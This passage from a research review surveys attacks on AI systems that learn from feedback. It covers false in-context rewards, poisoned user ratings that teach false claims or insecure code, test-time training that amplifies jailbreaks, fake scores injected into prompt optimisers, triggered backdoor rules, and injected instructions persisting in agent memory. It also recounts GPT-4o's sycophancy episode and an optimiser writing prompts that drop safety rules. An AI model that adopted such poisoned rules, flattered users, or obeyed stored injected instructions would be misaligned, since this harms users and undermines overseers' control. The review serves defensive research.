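The model must have used the feedback to some extent, because true feedback beat both missing and inverted feedback by 13 to 19 points. But even with every verdict inverted, its accuracy rose by 11 points on one task and 20 on the other, so the false feedback didn't teach it to prefer wrong answers. Monea and colleagues call such gains negligible, which seems too strong a word for the 20-point gain.

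Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, found larger benefits. They had GPT-4.1 play the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers to make 24. After each attempt, GPT-4.1, prompted separately, scored every step from 0 to 3, and the prompt for the next attempt included all previous attempts and their scores. The model solved 90% of the puzzles within 50 attempts, compared with 49% when the 50 attempts were independent. It did worse when they set all the scores to zero, or removed them and just asked for something different.

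In another model, Qwen3-32B, the amount of attention to an earlier answer during a writing task correlated with that answer's score in 29% of the attention heads examined, compared with about 5% expected by chance. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that determine how much each piece of text affects the next.) This is weaker evidence than the scores on the puzzles, because answers with high scores may also differ from the others in wording or position, and a head could be responding to those differences.

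### Evidence that rewards matter little

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested the idea more directly and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had Qwen-3.5-9B attempt the same programming problems and simulated science tasks repeatedly, with its earlier attempts and rewards in the prompt. The model did better with this record than without it, and improved by about the same amount when they replaced the rewards with random ones or removed them. When they flipped the rewards, so that the best attempts had the lowest scores, it did slightly worse on the programming problems but still clearly better than with no record.

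They then tested six models on 60 programming problems, keeping the same five past attempts in the prompt and changing only the rewards. True rewards beat random rewards, flipped rewards and an empty record in only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. This result slightly overstates how little the rewards mattered. In 213 combinations the record didn't help at all, so there was no improvement for the rewards to affect, and ties between true and false rewards were counted as evidence that rewards didn't matter. Still, 14 is less than 10% of the remaining 147 combinations.

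The models responded to past attempts mainly by copying them. With ten past attempts in the prompt, 34.3% of Qwen's new programs matched one of them, compared with 16.3% when the prompt contained only the problem. The rewards had an effect in the expected direction. Qwen repeated the best attempt 3.0% of the time when it was labeled with its true reward and 1.6% of the time when it was labeled with the lowest one. But moving that attempt to the end of the list, with its true reward, raised the rate to 13.2%. Marking every attempt as a complete failure reduced copying only from 30.5% to about 27%.

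The choice of task may explain much of the disagreement. Training on a lot of code teaches a model what good programs look like, so a score may add little. But that training can't teach it which category names a particular bank uses. Monea and colleagues went further by replacing the category names with meaningless labels, and found that the models learned nothing without feedback. A record of deliveries from two unknown sellers seems closer to that case, so false rewards might affect a purchasing agent more than a programming agent.

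Model size could also matter. Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and cheaper commercial ones such as GPT-5-mini, but none with more than 100 billion parameters. They also didn't test agents that turn their experience into written lessons.

### How false rewards could still do harm

Even if a model barely responds to its rewards, the software around it may act on them. The best method in Monea and colleagues' tests stored a guess only if the feedback marked it correct. With that method, false feedback would put wrong answers into the prompt as examples to follow, which is the same as planting false demonstrations.

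Random false rewards would add a larger share of wrong examples early on, when the model makes more mistakes. If 10% of verdicts were inverted at random, about 35% of the stored examples would be wrong while the model was right 17% of the time, as Llama was at the start on Banking77. Once the model was right 66% of the time, only about 5% of new examples would be wrong. An attacker could do more damage by approving wrong answers to one kind of question. Monea and colleagues inverted feedback only when the prompt included all guesses, so their results don't show how well such an attack would work when only approved guesses are stored.

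Early rewards may have a lasting effect for another reason too. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes tests in which DeepSeek, Gemini-2.5 and GPT-4.1 chose repeatedly between two options, X and Y, that paid out equally often. The models nearly always tried X first, and early wins made them more likely to stay with it. At one setting, DeepSeek chose X exactly half the time on average, with a standard deviation between runs of 45 percentage points (for people it was 18). The maximum possible is about 50, so in most runs the model must have chosen one option almost every time. An attacker who could fake the first few payouts might determine which option the model chooses for the rest of the run.

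Some systems generate their own rewards instead of receiving them from outside. Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) designed *TR-ICRL* this way because a model in use usually has no correct answers to learn from. Their system looks up similar questions that also lack answers, produces its own label, and uses that label to generate reward messages. Song and colleagues likewise let GPT-4.1 score its own work. An attacker could produce a false reward in such systems without intercepting a real one, by supplying text that misleads the model when it judges an answer.

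*Beyond Numeric Rewards* (2024) analyzes a deliberate attack on a language model agent in a dueling bandit, where the agent picks two options and learns which of them won. Whenever the agent picks a pair that includes the best option, the attacker alters the prompt so that this option has some chance of dropping out of the comparison. Under an assumption about how the agent chooses, the paper proves a lower bound on the resulting regret. The proof doesn't cover attacks that falsify a numerical reward, however.

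Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an attacker learns to choose false rewards that steer a language model toward a particular action. The tests by Monea and by Kwon inverted or randomised rewards without regard to what the model would do next. In the five-action tests on DPT, random false rewards raised regret to 37.2, while trained attackers raised it to 59.4, so tests with untargeted false rewards could also underestimate the risk to language models.

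## 2025 and 2026: user ratings and test-time training that change the weights

False rewards in a prompt affect only the systems that read that prompt. But if a company retrains its model on users' ratings, a false rating can change the model's weights for every user. The attacker may be an ordinary user with no access to anyone else's prompts.

### How ratings become weights

Preference tuning updates a model's weights from judgements about which of its answers people prefer. Many methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r and that people choose between two answers with probability

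P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Two equally good answers each win half the time. An answer that is one unit better wins 73% of the time, and one that is two units better wins 88%.

RLHF uses this model in two steps. The developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. For each pair of answers it minimises

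−log σ(β · [log(π(w)/μ(w)) − log(π(l)/μ(l))]).

Here w is the answer people preferred, l is the one they rejected, π is an answer's probability under the model in training, μ is its probability under the original model, and β is a scaling constant. The loss falls as w becomes more likely, and l less likely, than under the original model. A third method, KTO, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer.

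In offline tuning, the developer collects all the judgements before training starts. In online tuning, people judge new answers as the model learns, so early judgements affect which answers people see later. Many companies do something in between. They release a model, collect ratings of its answers, retrain it and release it again.

### False comparisons during online learning

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, attacked a learner that receives only comparisons, never numerical rewards. The learner fixes one sequence of actions as a baseline. Each time it tries a new sequence, it collects m human judgments of whether the new one is better than the baseline, then uses the share of wins to estimate a reward under the Bradley-Terry model. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns from these estimated rewards.

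The attacker can intercept people's judgements. If the new sequence follows the target policy, the attacker passes them on unchanged. Otherwise, the attacker replaces them with random judgements, drawn as if the new sequence were worth nothing.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a grid of 11 × 11 squares, where moving right was worth 0.8 and moving down only 0.2, the least of the five possible actions. The attacker wanted the learner to move down everywhere, and the baseline was a move down. Honest judges would prefer a move right to the baseline 65% of the time. The attack lowered this to 45%, which made moving right look worse than moving down, and the learner switched from moving right to moving down. The number of sequences the attacker had to tamper with grew more slowly than the total number of sequences because, as in the attacks on bandits, the learner soon stopped trying the other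 actions.

The theory is less impressive than the simulation. Yang and colleagues proved that the target policy is the best one under the false rewards, and that the learner will probably find a policy whose false reward is within ε of the target's. They also state that the learned policy will differ from the target by at most ε/H, where H is the number of steps in a sequence. This bound seems too strong when the target's reward is small. Suppose H is 1, ε is 0.1 and, under the false rewards, the target action earns 0.2 and every other action earns 0. A learner that takes the target action half the time loses 0.1, which is within ε, but its policy differs from the target by 50%, while the bound allows at most 10%.

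Their general limit on the attacker's effort is m times the number of sequences the learner samples. That is the most comparisons the learner could ask for, so the limit doesn't show that a few false comparisons are enough.

The same paper proposes a defence for cases where the attacker can flip at most C of the m comparisons for each sequence. If a sequence wins a share ō of its comparisons, the defence raises that share to ō + γ(1 − ō), with γ = C/(C + m). With C = 10 and m = 90, for example, 40% becomes 46% and 60% becomes 64%. The adjustment keeps sequences in the same order, so it can't repair a ranking that the attacker has reversed. Most of the protection must come from the other part of the defence, collecting far more comparisons than the attacker can flip.

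In the test of this defence, the learner chose the best action 97.72% of the time, whether or not it was under attack. But the settings imply about 8 trillion simulated comparisons for each move in each square. The attacker could flip about 5 million of these, or one in 1.6 million, so an undefended learner would probably have done just as well.

### The geometry of a target policy

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), Nika, Nöther and colleagues studied the offline case, in which the attacker adds false comparisons to an existing dataset. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, so each possible set of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per feature.

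The target policy has to beat every alternative by some margin. Each of these requirements sets a flat boundary in the space, so the points that meet all of them form a region with flat sides. Training on the honest data usually puts the learner outside this region, and each false comparison moves it closer. If the learner is already inside, the attacker doesn't have to add any false comparisons.

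One way to attack is to find the nearest point in the region and add identical comparisons that all pull towards it. The number required is roughly

(how strongly the honest data pull back at that point) ÷ 0.28,

rounded up, because 0.28 is the strongest pull that one comparison can exert. If the honest data pull back with a strength of 50, the attacker needs 180 comparisons. A comparison teaches nothing if its two answers have the same features, and it teaches very little if the learner would already have predicted the result with near certainty. The most useful one has a result that the learner, once at the attacker's chosen point, would predict with a probability of about 78%.

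When RLHF includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, the region has curved sides. With DPO, the attacker works directly with the policy's parameters and aims for a ball around the target's parameters. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to RLHF, as the target gets further from the original model.

This attacker knows the whole environment and can construct a pair of answers with any difference in features it needs. A chatbot's user has less power, because the user can't write the chatbot's answers.

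### LLM Hypnosis

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who, like any other user, can only write prompts and rate the model's answers. Because the model writes the answers, the attacker has to get it to make a false claim before ratings can teach it that claim.

The attacker does this by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then giving a thumbs-up when it picks the false one and a thumbs-down when it picks the true one. Qwen2.5-7B picked the false statement 47% of the time and GPT-5 43%. Zephyr-7B, the main model in the study, included the false statement in 68% of its answers, sometimes with other text.

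The attack works best when the model gives the false answer half the time. If the model gives it with probability p, the attacker can approve it in a share p of attempts. Each approval increases the log-odds of the false answer in proportion to 1 − p, so approval has little effect when the model already gives that answer nearly every time. The average effect per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.0475 when p is 5% and 0.0099 when p is 99%. A direct question about the false claim would usually produce no false answer to approve, and an order to repeat the claim would teach the model almost nothing.

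What the model learns from this odd prompt also has to affect how it answers an ordinary question. In a second version of the attack, the attacker adds the ordinary question to the end of the prompt so that the model learns to associate the two.

Hillel and colleagues first tested how much preference tuning could teach a model by putting false answers directly into the training data, which a user couldn't do. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of its answers to open questions. Its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

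The next table shows what an ordinary user could achieve, again with 200 poisoned examples in 2,000 unless it gives another number.

| What the attacker taught | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal exists | 51%, or 65% with the ordinary question added (5% before) | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples in 5,000; 16% in a first trial with 5,000 in 10,000 |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples in 5,000 |
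| Code that turns off a security check | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice results are probably less serious than they look. Each question had two options, so 51% is about what random guessing would give. The training prompts also paired a true statement with a false one, much as the test did, so the model may have learned mainly which of the two to choose when given both. That would explain why it went back to its original answer when simply asked what the animal was.

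The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in answers to open-ended requests. The attacker trained the model to write code that skips checking whether a website's security certificate is valid, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier than getting the model to describe the animal, because the model could already write such code and only had to become more likely to do so. To get it to describe the animal, the attacker had to overcome its tendency to say that no such animal existed.

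These results are for KTO. With DPO and the same 10% of poisoned data, the false claim appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. The claim appeared with both methods, but the drop from at least 51% to 11% suggests that the method matters a great deal. Hillel and colleagues instead call the two methods comparable and conclude that the weakness doesn't depend on the method. They tested the effects of training only on models with about 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-5 only to test whether a model would choose at random.

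### Can honest users outvote the attacker?

In a test with the financial news, Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. This challenges companies' general assumption that one user's false ratings will have little effect among millions of honest ones.

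They think the clean examples made little difference because most of them were about something else. A thumbs-up for a good recipe contains no information about the stock market. Suppose a company trains on 10,000 honest ratings, of which 20 are about a particular share. If somebody adds 100 false ratings about that share, they make up only about 1% of the data but outnumber the honest ratings on the subject by five to one. If the false ratings are about a made-up animal, there will be no honest ratings on the subject.

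The theoretical results of Nika and colleagues are compatible with what Hillel's group found. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, read those results as showing that an attacker must add false comparisons in proportion to the size of the original dataset, which would seem to conflict with the group's findings. But the results that grow with the dataset are upper bounds, which show that this many comparisons would be enough, not that the attacker needs them. Nika and colleagues' lower bound, which applies to DPO, shrinks as the honest dataset grows and eventually becomes uninformative.

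Honest users should still protect well against attacks on anything that many of them rate. An attacker who wanted a chatbot to be rude to everyone would be working against honest users' ratings in almost every conversation. Training on only some of the ratings would also help. If a company used a random 1% of them, an attacker would have to file about 10,000 false ratings to get 100 into the data, which is a lot of work for one person and easier to notice.

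But a large number of honest users can't correct a bias that they share.

### Products that retrain on their users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the harm, and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

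The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback and puts the number of weekly users at 500 million.

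The users in this episode were rating answers as OpenAI had asked, not attacking ChatGPT. But the episode confirms that user ratings affected the weights of a major product, and that a fault in those ratings could get past the company's checks. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other tests looked good, including a trial with a small number of users. That trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would do well on it.

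OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery, and the company has since said it would add one. But a test for a known fault can't cover every false claim that somebody might teach a model. The poisoned models in *LLM Hypnosis* scored about the same on general knowledge as they had before, so a company that checked only overall ability would have seen no reason to withhold them.

ChatGPT's updates were fairly rare, with five major ones to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. Cursor, the coding company that retrains Composer every few hours, also frequently retrains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject, and releases new versions throughout the day.

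Someone who wanted to corrupt Tab would be in much the same position as Hillel's attacker. They couldn't write the suggestions, but they could write the code that comes before them and decide which to accept. Tab handles so many requests that false acceptances would probably have little effect on its suggestions for common code, but a rarely used library would be an easier target. There seems to be no published test of such an attack on Cursor or any other deployed product, so it isn't clear whether a few hundred false acceptances would be enough, or whether the company already removes them.

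### Defending preference data

The most recent defences come from work on a different attack, in which somebody flips labels in an existing dataset so that the rejected answer appears to be the preferred one. Yang and colleagues found that flipping a label in DPO changes the parameter update by the same amount, whatever probability the model gives the correct answer. That amount is βv, where v is the difference between the features of the two answers. If the model gives the correct answer a 90% chance of winning the comparison, the original label pushes the parameters by 0.1βv and the flipped label pushes them by 0.9βv in the opposite direction. If the chance is 50%, each label pushes them by 0.5βv, again in opposite directions.

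The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of flipping a label before training starts. To reach a target policy, the attacker needs to flip a set of labels whose effects add up to the right total. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, so Yang and colleagues developed two methods, including a fast approximation that picks labels one at a time. They also proved that the attacker must flip at least g/(2β) labels, where g is the size of the push needed.

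The defender can do the same calculation. Flipping a label reverses the direction of v but doesn't change its length, so the defender can calculate how much damage each pair could do even after the dataset has been attacked. In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai used this in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* to design two defences that don't involve identifying the false labels. If the attacker can flip up to K labels, Trim-K removes the K pairs that could do the most damage. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

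The defences were tested on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. The score was the distance between the resulting policy and one trained on clean labels, so lower is better.

| Attack | No trimming | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the pairs with the largest possible effect | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Picks pairs to reach a target policy | 0.1296 | 0.1176 | 0.1232 |

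(In the second row, all three methods also include a penalty for moving away from the original policy.)

The first row is close to a best case for Trim-K. The attacker flipped the 48,000 most influential pairs and the defender removed the 48,000 most influential, so hardly any false labels can have survived. Trimming improved the result by only 9% against an attacker with a target policy, which is the more realistic threat.

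The defender also has to know K, or an upper limit on it. The guarantee fails if the guess is too low, and the defence discards good data if it is too high. Yang and colleagues found that the versions with the added penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of labels, but with fewer flips the defence could do more harm than the attack. In Hillel's dilution test, only 1% of the data was poisoned. The main experiments used a simple policy that scores answers on 384 features, so nobody yet knows how well trimming would work on a full language model.

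A simpler defense may suit the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. The attacker's prompts contain the answers the model is supposed to choose from, so a company could ignore ratings for any answer that mostly repeats its prompt. This would also discard some honest ratings, such as those from users who ask for corrections to a letter, and an attacker could probably get around the filter by describing the false claim in different words. A company could instead limit how many ratings each account can contribute on one subject. This wouldn't depend on the wording, but someone with many accounts could defeat it.

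### When the model rewards itself

Some systems change their weights during use without any ratings. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question many times and treats the most common final answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The training program adjusts the weights to make matching answers more likely. This works if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. The method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on a set of mathematics competition problems from 24.0% to 37.7%.

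In test-time reinforcement learning, the model calculates its own reward from the prompts it receives, so an attacker doesn't need to falsify one. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) mixed 60 harmful requests with every 100 mathematics problems. They then measured how often the model complied with other harmful requests from the same collection. In a separate test, they added harmless requests of the kind people normally send to chatbots.

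The table shows the attack success rate before and after training. The first three results columns each cover one collection of jailbreak prompts. The last column shows the effect of the harmless requests, measured on JailbreakV-28k.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts | Harmless requests added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% | 27% → 38% |
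| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% | 22% → 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% | 9% → 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% | 4% → 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% | 1% → 3% |

Training on harmful requests made the models safer in 13 of the 15 cases. Khattar and colleagues explain this as amplification, meaning that training reinforces a model's most common answer. A model that usually refuses will therefore refuse more. A model that usually complies should become more harmful, as Qwen2.5-1.5B did on the Llama Artifacts prompts.

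But Qwen2.5-0.5B complied with 74% of those prompts at first and with none of them afterwards, which is the opposite of amplification. The vote counting may explain this, because the program took the last token of each response as the "answer". Refusals tend to end with the same few words, while harmful responses end in many different ways. If 17 of 64 responses were refusals with the same ending and the other 47 all ended differently, refusal would win the vote. Khattar's group use this to explain why safety increased more than harmfulness did, but it also means that the most common behaviour doesn't always win the vote.

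Safety improved, but accuracy on the mathematics problems was 1.5 to 14 percentage points lower than after training without the harmful requests, even though the models saw as many problems. In eight of the 15 cases, the model ended up worse at mathematics than before this training, and in one of them Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell to zero. The models had begun to repeat stock phrases. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, often called a question "a classic problem" and gave the answer as 0. This repetition could also explain some of the apparent gain in safety, since a meaningless reply to a harmful request would count as harmless.

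The result for harmless requests may matter more for a real service, because training on them made all five models more willing to comply with harmful requests, even with no attacker involved. The training rewarded the models for following instructions, and they seem to have generalized this too broadly.

A deliberate attack can have a larger effect. Khattar and colleagues put a harmful request and a mathematics problem in the same prompt and told the model to answer both. The vote counted only the solution at the end of the response, so a response that also contained harmful material earned the full reward if its solution matched the majority. After this training, Llama-3-8B complied with 45% of the JailbreakV-28k requests, up from 1%, and its accuracy in mathematics was 3.3%. But the attack wasn't reliable. When the prompts contained a different collection of harmful requests, the same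 model became more harmful for the first 100 steps and then returned to normal.

Khattar's group also tried a filter that gave no reward unless the majority answer was a number. This stopped plain harmful requests from affecting Qwen2.5-0.5B, the only model they report results for, because neither a refusal nor a harmful answer normally ends in a number. The filter failed against the combined prompts, which always asked for a number.

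## 2025 and 2026: agents that rewrite their own instructions and lessons

Most companies that build on a commercial language model can't retrain it, but they can change the text it reads. Two methods do this automatically, without changing the model's weights. In prompt optimisation, one language model rewrites another's instructions to raise a score. In reflection, an agent reviews its past tasks and writes rules for later ones.

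The purchasing agent's note that seller A was unreliable would be a lesson of this kind. Because a model has to put the lesson into words, the wording can cover much more than the evidence supports, for example by ruling out everything A sells.

### False scores for a prompt optimiser

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, attacked two prompt optimisers. They used one of them, TextGrad, for most of their tests. It works in a loop:

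1. A model answers ten requests, following its current system prompt.
2. A separate program scores the answers, by default for helpfulness.
3. The optimiser reads the requests, answers and scores, then rewrites the system prompt to raise the scores.
4. The loop starts again with the new prompt.

GPT-4.1 both answered the requests and rewrote the prompt. The requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with 100 for the optimiser to learn from and another 300 for testing. Zhao and colleagues ran the loop for 50 steps and measured

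change = max(ASR₁, …, ASR₅₀) − ASR₀,

where ASR₀ is the attack success rate before the first rewrite. They took the highest value because a company might stop at any step. This makes small increases hard to interpret. If the true rate stayed at 7% and the 50 tests were independent, the highest result would be about 10% by chance alone, a change of +0.03.

The success rate started at 7% or 8% in every test.

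| What the attacker controlled | What the program scored | Highest success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Helpfulness (default) | 5% | −0.02 |
| Requests | Helpfulness, with a different scoring model | 24% | +0.16 |
| Requests | Correctness | 27% | +0.18 |
| Requests and scores | Harmfulness | 54% | +0.48 |
| Requests containing fake scores | Helpfulness (default) | 30% | +0.23 |
| Requests containing fake scores | Correctness | 56% | +0.48 |

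Harmful requests alone did no damage when the optimiser used the default score. After the first batch, it added instructions to put safety first, although its only assigned goal was helpfulness. With two other scores, the same requests made the model clearly less safe. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the default score also rewards harmlessness, while the other two separate it more strictly from helpfulness. A company could therefore weaken its own defences by choosing a score that seems sensible.

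In the test with manipulated scores, the optimiser still had the goal of raising helpfulness, but the scores it received measured harmfulness. It began writing prompts that told the model to disregard its safety rules. A second optimiser, Trace, gave a similar result of +0.45. Kwon and colleagues had found that models mostly ignored the rewards shown beside their past attempts. False scores may have had a much larger effect here because an optimiser is explicitly told to use the scores and writes down its conclusions.

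Faking scores is an easier attack, because the attacker doesn't need access to the scoring program. The attacker adds a fake score to each request, written as text, which is high if the request is likely to draw a harmful answer and low if it isn't. The optimiser treats the text as real feedback. This is a prompt injection, but its effect depends on the optimiser learning from the numbers.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a more realistic mixture, in which only 10% of the requests came from HarmBench and most of the rest were harmless. The change was +0.10. They compare this with the −0.02 in the first row of the table, but that test used only harmful requests. Since they didn't run the same mixture without fake scores, it isn't clear how much of the increase the fake scores caused.

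Their defence marks where each user's request begins and ends, so the optimiser can tell that a fake score is part of the request. This cut the change from +0.23 to +0.07, and the model's helpfulness scores were as high as without fake scores. An attacker who knew about the markers might also imitate them, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

### An optimiser that checks its edits

Some optimisers keep a rewrite only if it improves results on a separate set of validation questions. In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) attacked one of these, SkillOpt, using GPT-5.6 Luna. SkillOpt edits a file of instructions that the model reads before every task. The attacker can't change the file or the scoring program, but can contribute questions and their reference answers. Some of these questions contain a trigger, and their reference answer is a phrase the attacker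 chose.

The attack worked in all three runs on a question-answering task when 30% of the 400 training questions had false answers. The final instructions made the agent give the attacker's phrase on all 200 test questions that had the trigger and on none of the 200 that didn't. In the one run with a matching clean comparison, the agent answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly with the poisoned instructions and 171 with the clean ones.

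The validation questions in these runs had not been tampered with, but none contained the trigger, so the false rule did not affect the answers. Koh and colleagues found that such a rule can pass the check alongside an unrelated edit that raises the score.

A smaller attack, with 10 false answers among 100, produced the rule repeatedly, but no version containing it passed an honest check. The rule did pass in separate runs where 5, 10 or 20 of the 100 validation questions had false answers. In the run with 10, the new instructions scored 77 and the old ones 70. The new instructions matched all 10 false answers and got 67 of the 90 honest questions right. If the old instructions matched none of the false answers, they got 70 of the honest questions right, and SkillOpt replaced them with instructions that were worse at the real task.

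The attack failed on spreadsheet tasks, where the attacker wanted the model to write a particular phrase in a particular cell. None of the three runs kept that exact rule. The model that proposed edits tended to turn the phrase and the cell into general advice, such as a reminder about verification markers. Generalising in this way protects against an attacker who needs exact wording, but it helps one who wants a rule that is too broad.

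### Repeating past work

An agent can learn from its history without writing any rules. Many agents save completed tasks and look up the most similar ones when a new task arrives. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following and observed it in agents that search health records, plan a car's path and identify attacks on networks.

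Experience-following is useful if the stored work is good, but an agent that follows bad work repeats the mistake and may save the result as another example to follow. Xiong and colleagues compared four ways of running the health-records agent, which started with 100 records and used GPT-4o-mini.

| What the agent saved | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% |
| Every task | 13.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.4% |
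| Tasks whose answers matched the known correct ones | 38.9% |

The agent did worse when it saved every new record than when it saved none. Having a language model choose which records to save helped on this task but not on the driving task, where the agent succeeded 37.0% of the time with the model's selections and 40.5% with no new records. The strictest method did best on all three tasks, but it requires correct answers, which a company rarely has for the tasks it gives an agent. Deleting records that had led to poor results raised the health-records agent's accuracy further, to 42.7%.

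This study had no attacker, but it suggests that if an attacker planted one bad record, the agent itself could make the copies.

### A stored success or a stored order

Two attacks on agents' memories, *MemoryGraft* (December 2025) and *Zombie Agents* (February 2026), appeared after the work on prompt optimisers and before the attacks on reflection. Both put harmful text into an agent's memory. In *MemoryGraft* the text is a record of something that supposedly worked, while in *Zombie Agents* it is an instruction.

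If seller B could write to the purchasing agent's memory, it could add a false record in which paper ordered from B arrived early and passed every check. This would be a contextual learning trap, and it would work only if the agent found the record relevant and chose to imitate it. B could instead add an instruction to buy from B every time. This would be a persistent prompt injection, and the agent would only have to obey it.

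In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) tested false records on a data-analysis agent running GPT-4o. They wrote 100 records of sensible work and 10 that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a check on the data and marking it as passed. The bad records carried labels like "validated" and "safe". When the agent looked up records for 12 ordinary tasks, 23 of the 48 results (48%) were bad records, although these made up only 9% of the memory.

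Each search combined matching by words with matching by meaning, so a bad record needed to score well on only one of them. But Srivastava and He measured only which records the agent retrieved, not whether it followed them. They also assumed that the agent would run code it found in a document, because that code created the poisoned memory. An attacker who can get an agent to run code has more direct ways to do harm.

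They proposed two defences but didn't test them. In one, the agent adds a cryptographic signature to each record of a task it has completed and validated, and later ignores unsigned records. The other lowers the ranking of records that seem to break safety rules. Signatures should stop planted records, but they wouldn't help if an attacker misled the agent into writing a bad record itself.

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in web pages that agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash read during ordinary tasks. One type of agent remembered only its recent history, so new text would normally push an instruction out of its memory. The researchers told the agent to reread their page at every step, which kept the instruction in its memory for the whole test of more than 20 rounds.

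The other type of agent searched a database of 3,000 entries. After 300 rounds of exposure, the database held about 240 copies of the instruction, and about 23 of the top 50 search results contained it, even for unrelated tasks. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) point out in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that removing duplicates from memory would defeat an attack that needs so many copies.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the agent processed its history before saving it. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored raw text, about 12% when it stored reflections, and 3% to 15% when it refined its experience into short lessons. Summarising often removed the instruction. Yang and colleagues warn that even 15% is serious for an attack that can run commands on a computer.

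They also tested three prompt-based defences, and the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time against each. One repeats the user's task after the stored memories, and another warns that someone may try to change the task. The third puts markers around web content and tells the agent to ignore any instructions between them. Retrieved memories sit outside the markers, so this defence doesn't cover instructions already stored in memory.

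Torres and colleagues used email and calendar invitations to attack five memory systems. Their messages contained polite requests or false facts, such as a notice that a colleague's address had changed. The systems stored about 98% of the attacks, and the agents acted on about 60%. Two of the systems, including ExpeL, which draws lessons from past successes and failures, rewrote messages before saving them, and this sometimes removed the malicious part. Torres and colleagues' defence judges a memory's source and likely use before saving it, then checks it again when the agent retrieves it. They report that it greatly reduced the attack's success with little loss of usefulness.

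*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found that all five memory systems it tested were vulnerable to a single poisoned tool result, though to very different degrees. Torres and colleagues also tested three of these systems.

### Unusual cases that become general rules

In an attack on reflection, the agent writes the harmful rule itself, so the attack doesn't need to preserve an instruction. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, May 2026) introduced such an attack, called Obsessive Experience Poisoning. The attacker is an ordinary user who describes unusual problems, gives solutions that work for those problems but not in general, and warns that any other approach would be disastrous. The agent turns these cases into a rule and applies it to problems it doesn't fit.

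In one of their examples, the attacker gives an AI agent that books travel stories in which an agent booked a trip without checking the weather, and a hurricane or blizzard followed. The agent concludes that it must check the forecast before every booking. When a user later asks for a flight to an indoor business meeting, it makes an unnecessary weather search. One such search does little harm, but making one on every task costs money.

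In a medical example, the stories lead the agent to favour the diagnosis with the worst possible consequences. It then sees a patient with fever, a rash and painful joints after a trip to Southeast Asia. The right answer is chikungunya, but the agent picks dengue because dengue is more likely to kill.

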